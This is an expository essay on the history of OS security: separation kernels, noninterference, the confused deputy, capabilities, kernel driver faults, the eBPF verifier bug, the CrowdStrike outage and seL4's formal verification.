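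But the censor only reduces the leak and doesn't stop it. Suppose the red side can address each packet to any of 64 computers and sends ten packets a second. A malicious program could encode data in its choice of addresses, at 6 bits per packet or 60 bits a second, and every header would look legitimate. Rushby claimed only that a fairly simple censor could reduce the leak to an acceptable level. Walker mentioned a user who would accept hidden channels at about the speed of a teletype, but not at the speed of a line printer. By that standard 60 bits a second is probably acceptable, although it could leak an eight-character password in about a second.

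### Proof of separability

Verifying a separation kernel means showing that it provides the intended channels and no others. Rushby found it easier to prove that there were no channels at all, so he first "cut" the intended ones. If the red and black regimes communicate through a shared area of memory X, the verifier replaces X with X1 wherever red uses it and with X2 wherever black uses it. If the regimes are then completely isolated, X must have been the only channel between them. This proof is about a slightly different system from the one that will run. Rushby acknowledged that this might look specious to some readers, but he considered it sound because the only change is a substitution of names, whose consequences people can fully understand.

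The remaining task is to prove isolation. Let *red(s)* be what the red regime can see when the whole machine is in state *s*, and *black(s)* what the black regime can see. Each regime should be unable to tell the shared machine from a private one. Rushby's method, proof of separability, requires six conditions, stated here for red and required equally for every other regime:

1. When the machine carries out an operation for red, *red(s)* changes exactly as it would on red's private machine.
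2. The same operation leaves *black(s)* unchanged.
3. If *red(s)* = *red(t)*, the same activity by one of red's devices has the same effect on red's view in both states.
4. Activity by any other regime's device leaves *red(s)* unchanged.
5. If *red(s)* = *red(t)*, red's devices produce the same output in both states.
6. If *red(s)* = *red(t)*, the next operation carried out for red is the same in both states.

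The usual method at the time, information flow analysis, labelled each variable with a level and checked that operations didn't move data between the wrong labels. This method rejects the most basic thing a separation kernel does, which is to save red's registers and load black's when red gives up the processor. It does so because a single operation handles both colours, even though neither regime learns anything about the other. The method also couldn't describe interrupts (signals from devices that break into a running program), which are much of what a separation kernel handles.

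Verifiers could avoid the problem by analysing a high-level description of the kernel, but then they also had to prove that the code matched it. For KSOS, they produced only "illustrative" proofs of the code.

Rushby's conditions cover what is visible to a regime, but not when it becomes visible. In the SUE, a regime could signal to another regime that had a clock by holding the processor for a longer or shorter time. Nibaldi had already warned that verification does not easily detect such timing channels. A correct separation kernel also gives little assurance about the components running on it. The NSA stopped certifying products against its separation kernel standard in 2011, noting that conformance alone didn't give enough confidence in the larger system.

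### Noninterference

A program can leak information without breaking either of Bell and LaPadula's rules. Rushby (1984), in *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems*, illustrates this with an office where clerks fetch folders from vaults. A filing clerk in the Unclassified vault keeps 26 folders of different sizes. A Secret clerk, who is allowed to read Unclassified folders, asks for the 5th smallest, then the 14th, 9th, 7th, 13th and 1st. As letters of the alphabet, these numbers spell ENIGMA, which the filing clerk can write down in an Unclassified folder. Neither clerk has broken a rule, because the Secret clerk has only read down and the filing clerk has only written at his own level.

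Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer had proposed a definition that covers such cases in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). Instead of listing forbidden reads and writes, they asked whether the actions of high-level users make any difference to what low-level users see. Let *w* be a sequence of actions by everyone on the system, *purge(w)* the same sequence with all the high-level actions removed, and *low(w)* what the low-level users see after *w*. The high-level users do not interfere with the low-level ones if, for every possible *w*:

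*low(w) = low(purge(w))*

In the office, purging removes the Secret clerk's six requests. The filing clerk then has nothing to write down, so the Unclassified folder is different and the equation fails. The equation would also fail for a spooler whose deletions depended on what it had read in a Top Secret file.

This definition is too strict for the encrypting front end, where the red side is supposed to affect the black side, but only through the crypto or the censor. Security levels can't express this because they are transitive. If they allow information to flow from red to the censor and from the censor to black, they also allow it to flow directly from red to black. The front end needs an intransitive policy, which allows the first two flows but not the direct one.

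J. Thomas Haigh and William Young adapted noninterference to such policies in 1987, and Rushby reworked the theory in 1992. The intransitive version removes fewer actions. Let *ipurge(w)* be the sequence that remains after removing every action that could not have reached black through a chain of permitted steps, each later in the sequence than the one before. The requirement becomes:

*black(w) = black(ipurge(w))*

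where *black(w)* is what the black side sees after *w*. If red acts and the censor acts afterward, red's action stays in the sequence, because the censor may have passed something on. If the censor acts first and red acts afterward, with nothing following, red's action is removed. Black must then see the same thing whether or not red acted, so any direct path from red to black would violate the equation. The developers of the seL4 kernel later proved a version of this property for real code.

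The equation doesn't restrict what the censor may pass on. A censor that forwarded every byte of user data would satisfy it, because the data would have travelled by a permitted route, so somebody still has to check the censor against the policy.

### The confused deputy

A component can also do damage by using legitimate authority for the wrong purpose. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" set about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a commercial time-sharing company. The company kept a Fortran compiler in a directory called SYSX. A file called STAT, in the same directory, held the compiler's records of which language features people used. To let the compiler write to STAT, the staff gave it a "home files license", which allowed it to write to any file in SYSX.

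Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler's license allowed it to, so the operating system opened the file for the compiler and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

The access check worked as designed. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until somebody gave the compiler the license, and that person could have noticed the problem only by examining every place where the compiler wrote to a file.

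The obvious repairs don't work well. The compiler can't block all writes to other directories, because users have good reasons to send output there. It can't block all writes to SYSX, since some users may have legitimate access to it. A list of forbidden files would need an update whenever the staff added a sensitive one. Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its license, and no way to specify which one a given operation should use. Tymshare added a system call for switching between them, but some programs soon needed authority from more than two sources.

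Hardy's solution was to use capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable token that identifies an object and gives its holder specific rights to it. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file. The user would supply another for the debugging output instead of typing a file name, and a user with no right to write to the billing file would have no capability for writing to it. The same reasoning applies to an AI agent's tool that holds its own credentials and acts on names its caller supplies.

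A programmer could still send the debugging output to the statistics file by using the wrong capability. But the compiler could no longer reach the billing file by mistake, because it would hold no capability for that file.

### Critics of capabilities

Capabilities had influential critics. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) reconstructs an argument that Boebert made in 1984 against using them for military security. Alice works at a low security level and Bob at a high one. Alice has a capability to write to an area of memory at her level, and she stores a copy of it there. Bob is allowed to read from lower levels, so he can obtain the capability and use it to copy secrets into that area, which breaks the rule against writing to a lower level.

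Miller and colleagues reply that this works only if capabilities can travel anywhere data can. Most capability systems separate the two, so permission to read data from an area doesn't include permission to take capabilities from it. In those systems, Bob can read the low-level data but can't acquire Alice's right to write there.

Other critics said that an owner could never withdraw access after handing over a capability. Strictly speaking this is true, but Redell described a way around it in 1974. Alice gives Bob a capability to a forwarder, a small program that passes his requests on to the real object. When she wants to end his access, she disables the forwarder. Bob keeps his capability, but it and any copies he has given to others no longer work.

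A more persistent criticism came from researchers working on Java, who argued that any code holding a capability must be trusted to protect it. Miller and colleagues answer that a program can't pass on a capability if it has no channel to anyone else. That is a good answer for a compiler with no network connection, but it doesn't help much with a mail adapter, which needs an outside channel to do its job and could send the contents of any file it can read.

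### The Orange Book and the VAX security kernel

In 1983, the Defense Department published criteria for judging the security of commercial systems, known as the Orange Book after the colour of its cover. The book defined the trusted computing base as all of a system's protection mechanisms, which included trusted processes as well as the kernel. The definition still did not cover everything that had to be right. It assumed that administrators would enter settings such as clearances correctly, and a reader applying it could easily overlook an ordinary program like the mail adapter.

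The book ranked systems from D, the lowest class, to A1, the highest. In the top two classes, B3 and A1, developers had to divide the TCB into largely independent modules, give each module only the privileges it needed and keep out anything that protection didn't require. Rushby argued in 1984 that these rules suited his approach better than a single large kernel. Of the three properties that James Anderson had required of a reference monitor, only correctness depends on the monitor alone. Whether it is tamper-proof and whether every access goes through it depend on its surroundings, just as a guard in a hallway is useless if the offices have connecting doors. Rushby therefore wanted a separation mechanism at the bottom and a separate check for each kind of resource.

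A1 required much the same features as B3 but demanded stronger evidence. Developers had to write a formal specification of the TCB's design and show that it agreed with a mathematical model of the policy. They also had to show that the code matched the specification, but an informal argument was enough, even though Walker had rated this step as one of the two greatest risks. A1 was the highest class, but it therefore fell short of the full chain that Nibaldi had described in 1979, from the model through the specification and the program to the machine code.

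Honeywell's SCOMP became the first system to reach A1, in the mid-1980s. Digital Equipment Corporation aimed for the same class with a security kernel for its VAX computers. Paul Karger, who had broken into Multics for the Air Force, helped design it. The kernel divided a VAX into simulated computers, called virtual machines, and controlled what they could share. Each virtual machine could run one of Digital's ordinary operating systems. This design let customers keep their existing software and let the operating systems stay outside the TCB. The kernel performed well enough for the team to do much of its own development on it.

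Digital cancelled the product in 1990, before it went on sale, reportedly because the company expected too few customers and US export controls would have kept it from selling to many foreign ones. Ten years earlier, Walker had written that the Defense Department couldn't afford to maintain its own operating systems. He expected manufacturers to build secure ones with their own money once KSOS had shown it was possible, because he saw a large and rapidly growing market for them.

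## Since 1993: device drivers and other extensions inside the kernel

Microsoft released Windows NT in 1993, and Linux reached version 1.0 a year later. Their designers did not follow the security-kernel projects. In both systems, file handling, networking and most device drivers run inside one large kernel, and an administrator can load more code into it later. These extensions run with the kernel's full privileges, so a sound-card driver is part of the TCB for every policy on the machine.

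This design is fast, and it lets hardware makers write their own drivers. *Improving the Reliability of Commodity Operating Systems* (Swift, Bershad and Levy, 2005) reports that by 2003 there were more than 35,000 different drivers, in over 120,000 versions, across Windows XP desktops. Many driver programmers had much less kernel experience than the people who built the operating system. Vendors such as Microsoft couldn't even identify all the extensions in use, let alone test every combination.

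### Counting bugs in Linux drivers

In the 2001 paper *An Empirical Study of Operating Systems Errors*, Chou, Yang and colleagues tested whether drivers had more errors than the rest of the Linux kernel. They used a modified compiler to search 21 versions of the kernel, spanning seven years, for violations of twelve programming rules. One rule was to release every lock after using it. A lock stops two pieces of code from changing the same data at once. Another rule was to check whether a request for memory had failed before using the result.

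Drivers made up about 70% of the code, so they would have had the most errors even if driver programmers were as careful as everyone else. For each rule, Chou and colleagues therefore divided the number of errors by the number of places where a programmer could have broken the rule. For four of the rules, the rate in drivers was almost three times the rate elsewhere, and for locks it was almost seven times.

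They suggested two reasons. People who write drivers tend to know the device better than the operating system, and few sites have any given device, so a driver gets less testing than the core of the kernel. Errors also clustered where programmers who didn't know a rule had copied and pasted code, much as faults cluster by server in today's MCP tools. The study covered only simple mistakes a compiler can find and weighted them equally, so it doesn't show how many an attacker could have used.

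Palix, Thomas and colleagues (2014), in *Faults in Linux 2.6*, repeated the work on later versions. Chou's team hadn't released its checkers, so Palix's team wrote its own and first tried them on the last version Chou's team had studied. They found a similar pattern, with a lock error rate in drivers more than eight times the rate elsewhere. They then examined every version from 2.6.0 (December 2003) to 3.0 (July 2011).

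The kernel grew by 160% over that period but the number of faults rose by only 12.5%, so faults per line fell by 57%. Drivers still contained the most faults, but from version 2.6.19 onward their fault rate was only average, and code for particular types of processor had a higher rate. Palix and colleagues credit the attention that reviewers gave to drivers after the first study. The improvement may be smaller for other kinds of mistake, since Linux developers had known for ten years which kinds researchers were counting. The average fault still survived for two and a half to three years.

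Each machine relies on only some of this code. In Linux 2.4.1, the default configuration for a PC included about 72,000 of the 1.25 million lines of driver code. But the selection depends on the hardware, so testing one machine's kernel provides little evidence about another's.

### Nooks

A lower fault rate doesn't limit the damage from the faults that remain. Swift and colleagues cite a Microsoft figure that drivers caused 85% of recently reported Windows XP failures. They built Nooks, an addition to Linux that let existing drivers stay in the kernel but kept most of their faults from crashing it.

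Under Nooks, a driver has its own memory map, which lets it write only to its own part of the kernel's memory. Every call between the driver and the kernel goes through a wrapper that checks the arguments where it can. If the driver needs to change one of the kernel's data structures, it works on a copy, and Nooks copies the changes back afterward. Nooks also records every resource the driver is using, so that when the driver fails, Nooks can release those resources, unload the driver and start a fresh copy.

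To test Nooks, Swift and colleagues deliberately damaged five extensions: a sound driver, two network drivers, a file system and a small web server. They ran 400 trials on each, with five random errors per trial, both with and without Nooks. Linux crashed 317 times without Nooks and 4 times with it. Failures that disabled an extension without crashing the machine fell less, from 512 to 212. Restarting worked well for drivers, but restarting the file system lost or corrupted files in 90% of cases until the researchers made Nooks write pending data to disk first.

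The overhead depended on how often the extension and the kernel called each other. Playing music was no slower. Sending data over the network was about 3% slower, although processor use roughly doubled. The web server's throughput fell by more than half.

Nooks was designed for "mistakes, not abuse". Drivers still ran in privileged mode, so a malicious one could change the memory map. Nooks also couldn't detect the error when a driver stayed within its own memory but returned a network packet one byte short. It would have missed the mail adapter's blind copy for the same reason. Nooks made crashes much rarer, but drivers remained in the TCB, and it added 22,000 lines of its own code.

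### Moving the driver out of the kernel

A microkernel does only basic jobs such as managing memory and passing messages. Drivers and file systems run outside it as ordinary programs, each with its own memory and only the rights it needs. A faulty network driver can still lose or alter packets, but it can't overwrite the kernel. This protection also depends on limiting where the device itself can write, which the seL4 proof assumes.

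Microkernels were popular in the 1980s but gained a reputation for being slow. A request for a service takes two switches between user and privileged mode in an ordinary kernel, but four with a microkernel, plus two switches between programs. *The Jury Is In* (Biggs, Lee and Heiser, 2018) reports that IBM lost about $2 billion on one microkernel system. It argues that the L4 microkernel solved the speed problem in 1993 by cutting a round trip between programs to a fraction of a microsecond.

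Heiser (2025), in *Why change the kernel*, roughly estimates how much processor time a busy machine would spend on switching. It assumes 61,000 requests a second, each with two round trips of 1,000 processor cycles, which comes to 122 million cycles a second, or about 4% of one 3 GHz core. The estimate covers only the switching, but it suggests that speed is no longer a strong reason to keep every driver in the kernel. Compatibility is a better reason, because existing drivers are written to run in the kernel and somebody would have to adapt them.

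### Would a microkernel have stopped real attacks?

Biggs and colleagues tried to measure the security benefit. They examined what all 115 Linux vulnerabilities rated critical in a public database as of late 2017 would have done in a hypothetical system built on seL4 with the same features as Linux. They judged the damage to a hypothetical bug-free application that needed a network connection, file storage and a screen.

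Two of the authors classified each vulnerability separately, and the third decided where they disagreed. Three entries had too little information. The other 112 divided as follows:

| Effect in the imagined system | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless to the application | 33 | 29% |
| Harmless only if the microkernel is verified | 12 | 11% |
| Can stop a service but not expose or alter data | 19 | 17% |
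| Can still expose or alter data | 43 | 38% |
| Unaffected by the change of design | 5 | 4% |

The first row includes a bug in a driver for wireless USB devices. In Linux, a crafted packet could make the driver overwrite kernel memory and possibly run the attacker's code with full privileges. In the imagined system, the attacker would control only that driver, which the application doesn't use. The last row includes a touchscreen driver with access to a shared hardware connection, through which it could replace the phone's start-up software. Even a verified kernel couldn't help, because the attacker's code would run before the kernel.

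The paper's headline figure is that 96% of the vulnerabilities would no longer be critical. But that 96% includes the 43 that could still expose or alter the application's data, which many security policies are meant to prevent. The 40% in the first two rows is a better measure of what the design would eliminate.

Even that figure depends on judgements about a system nobody had built, made by people who favoured the design. Heiser had spent about a quarter of a century on microkernels and did the study with two undergraduates. In a blog post about the results, *Microkernels really do improve security* (2018), Heiser called the use of Linux in security-critical systems "professional malpractice". The paper assumes that the imagined system gives each component minimal rights, and that the application protects itself against the services it uses, for instance by encrypting its network traffic.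 The paper acknowledges that most existing applications don't do this.

They also made some assumptions that count against microkernels, such as treating control of the screen as a serious compromise. They estimate a statistical uncertainty of about nine percentage points, but this doesn't cover bias in the classifications. The study also doesn't count new bugs that developers would introduce while splitting Linux into components. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, acknowledges critical vulnerabilities in three commercial microkernel systems. It would be useful to have outsiders classify the same list without knowing the original answers. The general direction of the result is still believable, since an attacker can do less with a bug in a driver that can't reach the kernel.

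### Checking the extension before it runs

The other approach leaves the extension in the kernel but checks its code first. *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (1993), by Robert Wahbe and colleagues, described how to do this by rewriting the extension's machine code. The extension gets a block of memory whose addresses all begin with the same digits, say 5A. Before each instruction that writes to memory, the rewriting tool inserts instructions that force the address to begin with 5A. A write to 10002040 then goes to 5A002040 instead, which belongs to the extension. The tool restricts jumps in a similar way, so the extension can't skip the added instructions. The loader checks that they are all in place, so the kernel has to trust that check but not the rewriting tool.

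George Necula and Peter Lee removed the added instructions in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996). In their method, called proof-carrying code, the extension's author supplies a proof that the code obeys the kernel's safety rules. The kernel determines from the code what must be proved, then checks the proof. Checking a proof is quick even though finding one can be hard, and the kernel doesn't need to trust whoever wrote it. If someone alters the code before it reaches the kernel, the proof will fail the check unless the altered code is also safe.

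But the kernel relies on the program that works out what to prove. In *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (2001), Andrew Appel noted that this program had 23,000 lines of C in one implementation. A mistake in it could make the kernel accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

Linux has used a related method on a large scale since 2014. Its eBPF system lets users load small programs into the kernel, mainly to filter network traffic and monitor the machine. A verifier inside the kernel checks each program without requiring a proof from the programmer. It follows the possible paths through the program, tracks the range of values each register could hold, and rejects the program if any path might reach memory outside the permitted areas.

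In 2020, Manfred Paul used an error in this range tracking to take control of a Linux machine at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest. The verifier knew the lowest and highest possible values of a 64-bit register and wanted the range of its lower 32 bits. It found this by cutting both limits down to 32 bits, which an attacker could exploit as follows:

1. The program gives the register a possible range of 1 to 2^32 + 1. The lower 32 bits of both limits equal 1, so the verifier concludes that the lower half must be exactly 1.
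2. When the program runs, the register actually holds 2, which is within the original range.
3. The program does arithmetic that turns 1 into 0 but turns 2 into 1. The verifier expects 0, and the real result is 1.
4. The program multiplies the result by a large number and adds it to a permitted address. The verifier believes that it has added zero, but the address now points to kernel memory outside the permitted area.

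The attacker needed no administrator rights, only permission to load an eBPF program, which Linux then gave to ordinary users by default.

In *Verifying the Verifier* (2023), Harishankar Vishwanathan and colleagues checked the verifier's range tracking in 16 versions of Linux. They found new bugs in older versions and proved that the range tracking in the newest, 5.19, was sound. But the verifier also saves time by skipping paths that look equivalent to ones it has already checked. The same year, Google researchers testing it with automatically generated programs found that it sometimes skipped unsafe paths. Version 5.19 had this bug too. The proof about ranges was correct, but safety also depended on the code that decided which paths to skip.

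Linux now refuses eBPF programs from ordinary users by default. So in practice, its developers treat the verifier as a good defence against mistakes but don't rely on it alone to stop deliberate attacks.

### The CrowdStrike outage

Security products have good reasons to run in the kernel. Pavel Yosifovich, an expert on Windows, told CIO Dive that a kernel driver can examine a new program and stop it before it does anything. A security product running as an ordinary program would be notified only afterward, and malware with the same privileges could switch it off.

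CrowdStrike's Falcon, which detects attacks on companies' computers, therefore included a Windows kernel driver. The driver had passed Microsoft's tests. To keep up with new attacks, CrowdStrike frequently sent it data files describing what to look for, and these didn't go through the same tests.

According to the company's root-cause analysis of August 2024, one type of rule in these files had 21 fields, but the Falcon code that applied the rules supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed at first because the early rules accepted anything in the last field, so the driver never tried to read the missing value. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a rule that did test that field. The driver read past the end of its list and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's program for checking new files had approved the file containing this rule because it was also written for 21 values.

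CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then many machines were crashing at every startup before they could download the correction, so staff had to repair large numbers by hand. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines (OKdiario, *En 2024 un fallo de CrowdStrike afectó a 8,5 millones de equipos*, 2026). It still disrupted airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency services, and cost Fortune 500 companies alone more than $5 billion, according to CIO Dive.

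In 2005, Swift and colleagues named virus detectors as good candidates for isolation. Nooks could catch an invalid memory access like this one, but its designers assumed that most driver faults would go away after a restart. Falcon would have read the same file after restarting and failed again. Nooks could be set to stop restarting an extension that kept failing, so the computer would probably have kept running without Falcon's protection. For most of the affected organisations, that would have been much better than having no working computer.

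### How far Windows has changed

Four months after the outage, Microsoft promised to require gradual releases of security updates and to develop ways for security products to work outside the kernel. In June 2025, Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced a private preview of the Windows endpoint security platform for selected vendors. The platform became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026, according to Microsoft's *What's next* (2026).

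Under the new arrangement, Windows watches for events inside the kernel and reports them to the security product, which runs as an ordinary program. The first version covers files, processes, the registry (where Windows keeps its settings) and the system's internal objects, according to IlSoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11*. The product can ask Windows to block some kinds of activity, which partly answers Yosifovich's concern. Windows can also recover if a product or one of its rules causes problems at start-up. A faulty product can still slow the machine down or block the wrong thing, but it is less likely to crash the kernel.

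The platform moves trust from many vendors' drivers to a shared component that Microsoft maintains. Less third-party code must be trusted, but a flaw in the shared component could weaken several security products at once.

Vendors are only starting to adopt the new platform. Bitdefender and Sophos planned to support it in the last quarter of 2026, and CrowdStrike support and a preview from Microsoft Defender were due in the first quarter of 2027. Microsoft is also encouraging hardware makers to use drivers that run outside the kernel, or standard ones supplied with Windows, but it has not generally banned other companies' kernel drivers. IlSoftware.it reports that CrowdStrike presents the platform as an addition to Falcon's existing kernel protections, so Falcon will probably still have a driver in the Windows kernel after CrowdStrike adopts it.

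## Since 2004: seL4, a kernel with a machine-checked proof

Moving drivers out of the kernel limits the damage they can do, but every program on the machine still relies on the microkernel. In late 2004, researchers at the University of New South Wales and NICTA, a research centre funded by the Australian government, began work on seL4, a microkernel that they could prove correct. In July 2009 they completed a machine-checked proof that its C code does only what its specification allows.

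Security-kernel teams had wanted such a proof thirty years earlier. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, recall that the UCLA Secure Unix team finished 90% of its specification but only 20% of its proofs about the code. The team's simplifications for the proof also made its kernel about ten times slower. The seL4 team wanted a complete proof of a kernel fast enough for real products.

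### What the kernel does

seL4 runs threads, which are sequences of instructions that the processor can pause and resume. It gives each thread an address space, which determines the memory the thread can reach. Threads communicate by sending messages through endpoints, and they need capabilities to use an endpoint, a block of memory or another thread. The kernel has only six system calls. Five require a capability, and the sixth lets a thread give up the processor.

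Like other microkernels, seL4 leaves out file systems and drivers, except the driver for the timer that triggers thread switches. To read a file, a program therefore sends a message to the file system's endpoint.

seL4 handles its own memory in an unusual way. Most kernels take memory from a common pool whenever they need to record something, such as the state of a new thread. In seL4, a program that wants a new thread must hand over some of its own free memory for the kernel's records. A greedy program therefore can't use up the kernel's memory at everyone else's expense. The rule also made the later security proofs possible, because it divides the kernel's data clearly among the programs that paid for it.

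### Designing for the proof

Kernel developers usually start from the hardware and design for speed, while people who prove programs correct prefer to start from a simple mathematical model. The seL4 team compromised by writing a prototype in Haskell, a programming language close to mathematics. The prototype could run real programs on a simulated machine, and a tool could translate it into the language of the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. The developers then rewrote it by hand in C, because Haskell needs supporting software much larger than the kernel itself.

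They also made the kernel's behaviour easier to reason about. Most system calls check the caller's arguments and authority before changing anything. Once those checks succeed, the call can't fail, so the kernel never has to undo a half-finished operation.

Interrupts were harder, because if a device can break into the kernel at any moment, the proof has to consider what might change between any two instructions. seL4 mostly keeps interrupts off while the kernel runs. During long operations, it polls for waiting interrupts at a few chosen points. If it finds one, it stops, handles the interrupt and restarts the operation, including its checks.

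This simplicity makes seL4 slower to respond to interrupts. Klein and colleagues calculated that a response might take up to 481 microseconds on their test board, roughly ten times as long as they thought achievable. Adding more points where the kernel could stop to handle interrupts would have shortened the delay, but most of them would have taken a lot of work to prove safe.

### Three descriptions of one kernel

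The proof connects three descriptions of seL4:

- The **abstract specification** defines what each system call does, using simple structures such as sets and trees.
- The **executable specification**, which comes from the Haskell prototype, defines how the kernel does it.
- The **C code** is what the developers compile.

The scheduler, for example, chooses the next thread to run. In the abstract specification, it may pick any ready thread or an idle thread that does nothing. In the executable specification, it searches a set of queues, starting with the highest priority. The C code implements those queues with pointers and arrays.

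The team proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one, and that the C code refines the executable one. A concrete program *C* refines an abstract program *A* if:

*behaviours(C) ⊆ behaviours(A)*

A behaviour here is a possible sequence of states, counting only what users' programs can observe. The scheduler is a valid refinement because the abstract specification allows it to pick any ready thread, and it always picks the one with the highest priority. Refinement is transitive, so the two proofs together show that the C code refines the abstract specification.

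Nobody can check every sequence separately, so the proof goes one operation at a time. It uses a relation *R*, which defines when an abstract state *σ* and a concrete state *s* represent the same situation. For each system call, the team had to show:

*If R(σ, s) holds and the concrete call can take s to s′, then the abstract call can take σ to some σ′ for which R(σ′, s′) holds.*

They also had to show that the concrete call always finishes and never does anything undefined, such as reading from an invalid address. The proof covers malicious callers because it assumes a user's program can change any memory it can reach and make any call.

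### A small refinement proof

Suppose a program holds a capability A for a block of memory. It makes two copies, B and C, and gives them to other programs. The holder of B makes a further copy, D. Another capability, E, refers to something else. When the first program wants the memory back, it revokes the copies.

The abstract state is a family tree, with B and C under A, and D under B. The abstract operation *revoke(x)* deletes every descendant of *x*.

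A tree is awkward to store, so the concrete state is a list in which each capability has a depth:

*A0, B1, D2, C1, E0*

The concrete *revoke(x)* reads the entry after *x*. If that entry's depth is greater than *x*'s, *revoke* deletes the entry and reads the next one. Otherwise it stops.

The relation *R* requires the list to contain the same capabilities as the tree, with the correct depths, and to place all of a capability's descendants directly after it. If *R* holds before the call, the proof runs as follows:

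1. The descendants of *x* come directly after *x*, and all of them have a greater depth.
2. The entry after the last descendant, if there is one, is not below *x* in the tree. Its depth is therefore no greater than *x*'s, and the loop stops there.
3. The concrete call has deleted exactly the descendants of *x*, as the abstract call does.
4. Removing whole branches leaves the order and depth of the other entries unchanged, so *R* still holds.

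If the programmer had written the test as "depth is exactly one more than *x*'s", revoking B would still work, because D has depth 2. But revoking A would delete B and then stop at D, leaving two programs with access to memory that A's owner treats as recovered. A tester who only tried B would miss the bug, but the proof would fail at step 3.

A mistake elsewhere could also break a correct *revoke*. Suppose the copying operation put a new copy of A at the end of the list:

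*A0, B1, D2, C1, E0, F1*

F now looks like a copy of E, and revoking A will miss F. To rule this out, the prover has to show that copying and every other operation that could change the list also preserve *R*.

The real kernel has the same two representations, a tree in the abstract specification and a linked list with depth information in the executable one. The team proved more than 150 invariants, which are properties that every operation must preserve. Proving them took 80% of the effort in the first refinement proof.

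### What the proof cost and found

The original kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembler, which is code written directly in the processor's own instructions (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009). In a 2010 summary, Heiser and the rest of the team put the proof at about 200,000 lines, including libraries and proofs that their tools had generated. By 2022, the project had more than a million lines of proof, according to *The seL4 Verification Journey* (Andronick, 2022).

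Klein and colleagues broke down the effort as follows:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Design, prototype and C code | 2.2 |
| General proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Writing the two formal specifications | 0.5 |
| Proof from abstract to executable specification | 8 |
| Proof from executable specification to C | 3 |
| Proof of integrity | 0.6 |
| Proof of confidentiality, including changes to the kernel and specification | 3.4 |
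| Check of the compiled code | 2 |

The seL4 team estimated that another team could build and verify a similar kernel in eight person-years, because the tools now existed. That would be twice the usual effort for a kernel of this size with no proof. A new team might well have needed longer, since the estimate came from the people who knew the tools best.

Before the C proof began in earnest, student projects and work on a version for Intel processors had uncovered 16 defects in the C code. The proof found another 144. This isn't a fair comparison of proof and testing, because the students weren't testing the kernel systematically. But many of the bugs were serious enough to crash the kernel or create a security hole. In one case, the code expected the hardware to report zero when no interrupt was waiting, but the hardware reported 255.

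The earlier proof, between the two specifications, led to about 500 changes, roughly half of which corrected bugs. These bugs included missing checks on caller-supplied input. Simple typing errors were also surprisingly common, even though the executable specification had already been tested a fair amount.

Developers have to update the proof whenever they change the kernel. A new system call that combined a short series of existing ones took a day to write and about a week to verify. Another change affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to verify, because it let the kernel create and delete capabilities where the invariants had previously ruled this out.

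### From correct to secure

A correct kernel could still be insecure if its specification allowed something dangerous. The team therefore proved security properties of the abstract specification, and refinement extended most of these properties to the C code.

The integrity proof starts from a policy that sorts threads and memory into groups and lists the rights each group has over the others. If the system's capabilities match the policy, no system call by an untrusted program can change anything the program has no right to change, or give any program more authority than the policy allows.

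The policy has to meet some conditions, such as not letting a program in one group pass capabilities to another group. The theorem also doesn't apply to programs with complete control over another group. Like the trusted processes of the 1970s, these programs need separate verification, but the theorem can still show that everything else is confined.

Confidentiality was harder to extend from the specification to the code, because refinement doesn't automatically preserve it. For example, an abstract specification might allow the kernel to set a variable to either 0 or 1. A program that always copies a secret bit into the variable refines that specification, since it produces only permitted values, but anyone who can read the variable learns the secret.

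The team had to remove every such choice that a user's program could observe, which took almost as long as the confidentiality proof itself. They also changed the scheduler to rotate between groups on a fixed timetable, so a group couldn't send signals by affecting which one ran next. They could then prove that the C code satisfied a form of intransitive noninterference, the property Rushby had studied for separation kernels.

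This proof revealed many other channels between programs, some of which surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. The team dealt with them by restricting how the system may be configured. To get the confidentiality guarantee, a user has to disable all interrupts except the timer's, so drivers must repeatedly check their devices for events. If other interrupts are enabled, the same proved code runs without the guarantee.

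To reduce configuration mistakes, the team created a language for describing which capabilities each program should hold, and a program that sets up the machine to match that description. By 2014 they had proved the set-up program's design correct, but not its C code.

### From C to machine code

The 2009 proof relied on the compiler to translate the C code correctly. Ken Thompson's lecture had shown that a compiler could be deliberately sabotaged, although an accidental bug was more likely.

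The team first tried CompCert, a C compiler with its own correctness proof. The verified kernel initially crashed when compiled with it, because the instructions for linking, the step that joins compiled pieces into one program, relied on GCC compiler behavior that the C language doesn't guarantee. The fix was easy, but neither the kernel's proof nor the compiler's covered this assumption about compiler behavior.

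They then compared GCC's output with the source code directly:

1. One tool translates the machine code of each function into a mathematical description, using a model of Arm processors that researchers had tested against real chips.
2. Other tools convert this description and the C function into the same form.
3. Automatic solvers try to prove that the compiled function does nothing the C function doesn't allow.

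This method should also catch a trap door that a compiler inserts into a function the method covers, because the extra behaviour would have no counterpart in the source. The method worked for every function in the original proof except those that control the hardware directly, when GCC used a modest level of optimisation. At the higher level normally used for seL4, it succeeded for only 214 of 266 functions. Staying at the modest level made the system calls the team measured 15% to 38% slower.

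### What the proof takes for granted

The seL4 Foundation, which now oversees the project, publishes a list of the proof's assumptions. Each assumption identifies a trusted component that still needs some other kind of evidence. The foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports that, even in verified configurations, developers have found small defects in the boot code and in assumptions about hardware and compilers.

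The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* begins with assembly code, about 340 lines on Arm. Much of it saves one thread's registers and restores another's when a program enters or leaves the kernel. If it missed a register, one program could see another's value. If it returned to a user's program without leaving privileged mode, that program would control the machine.

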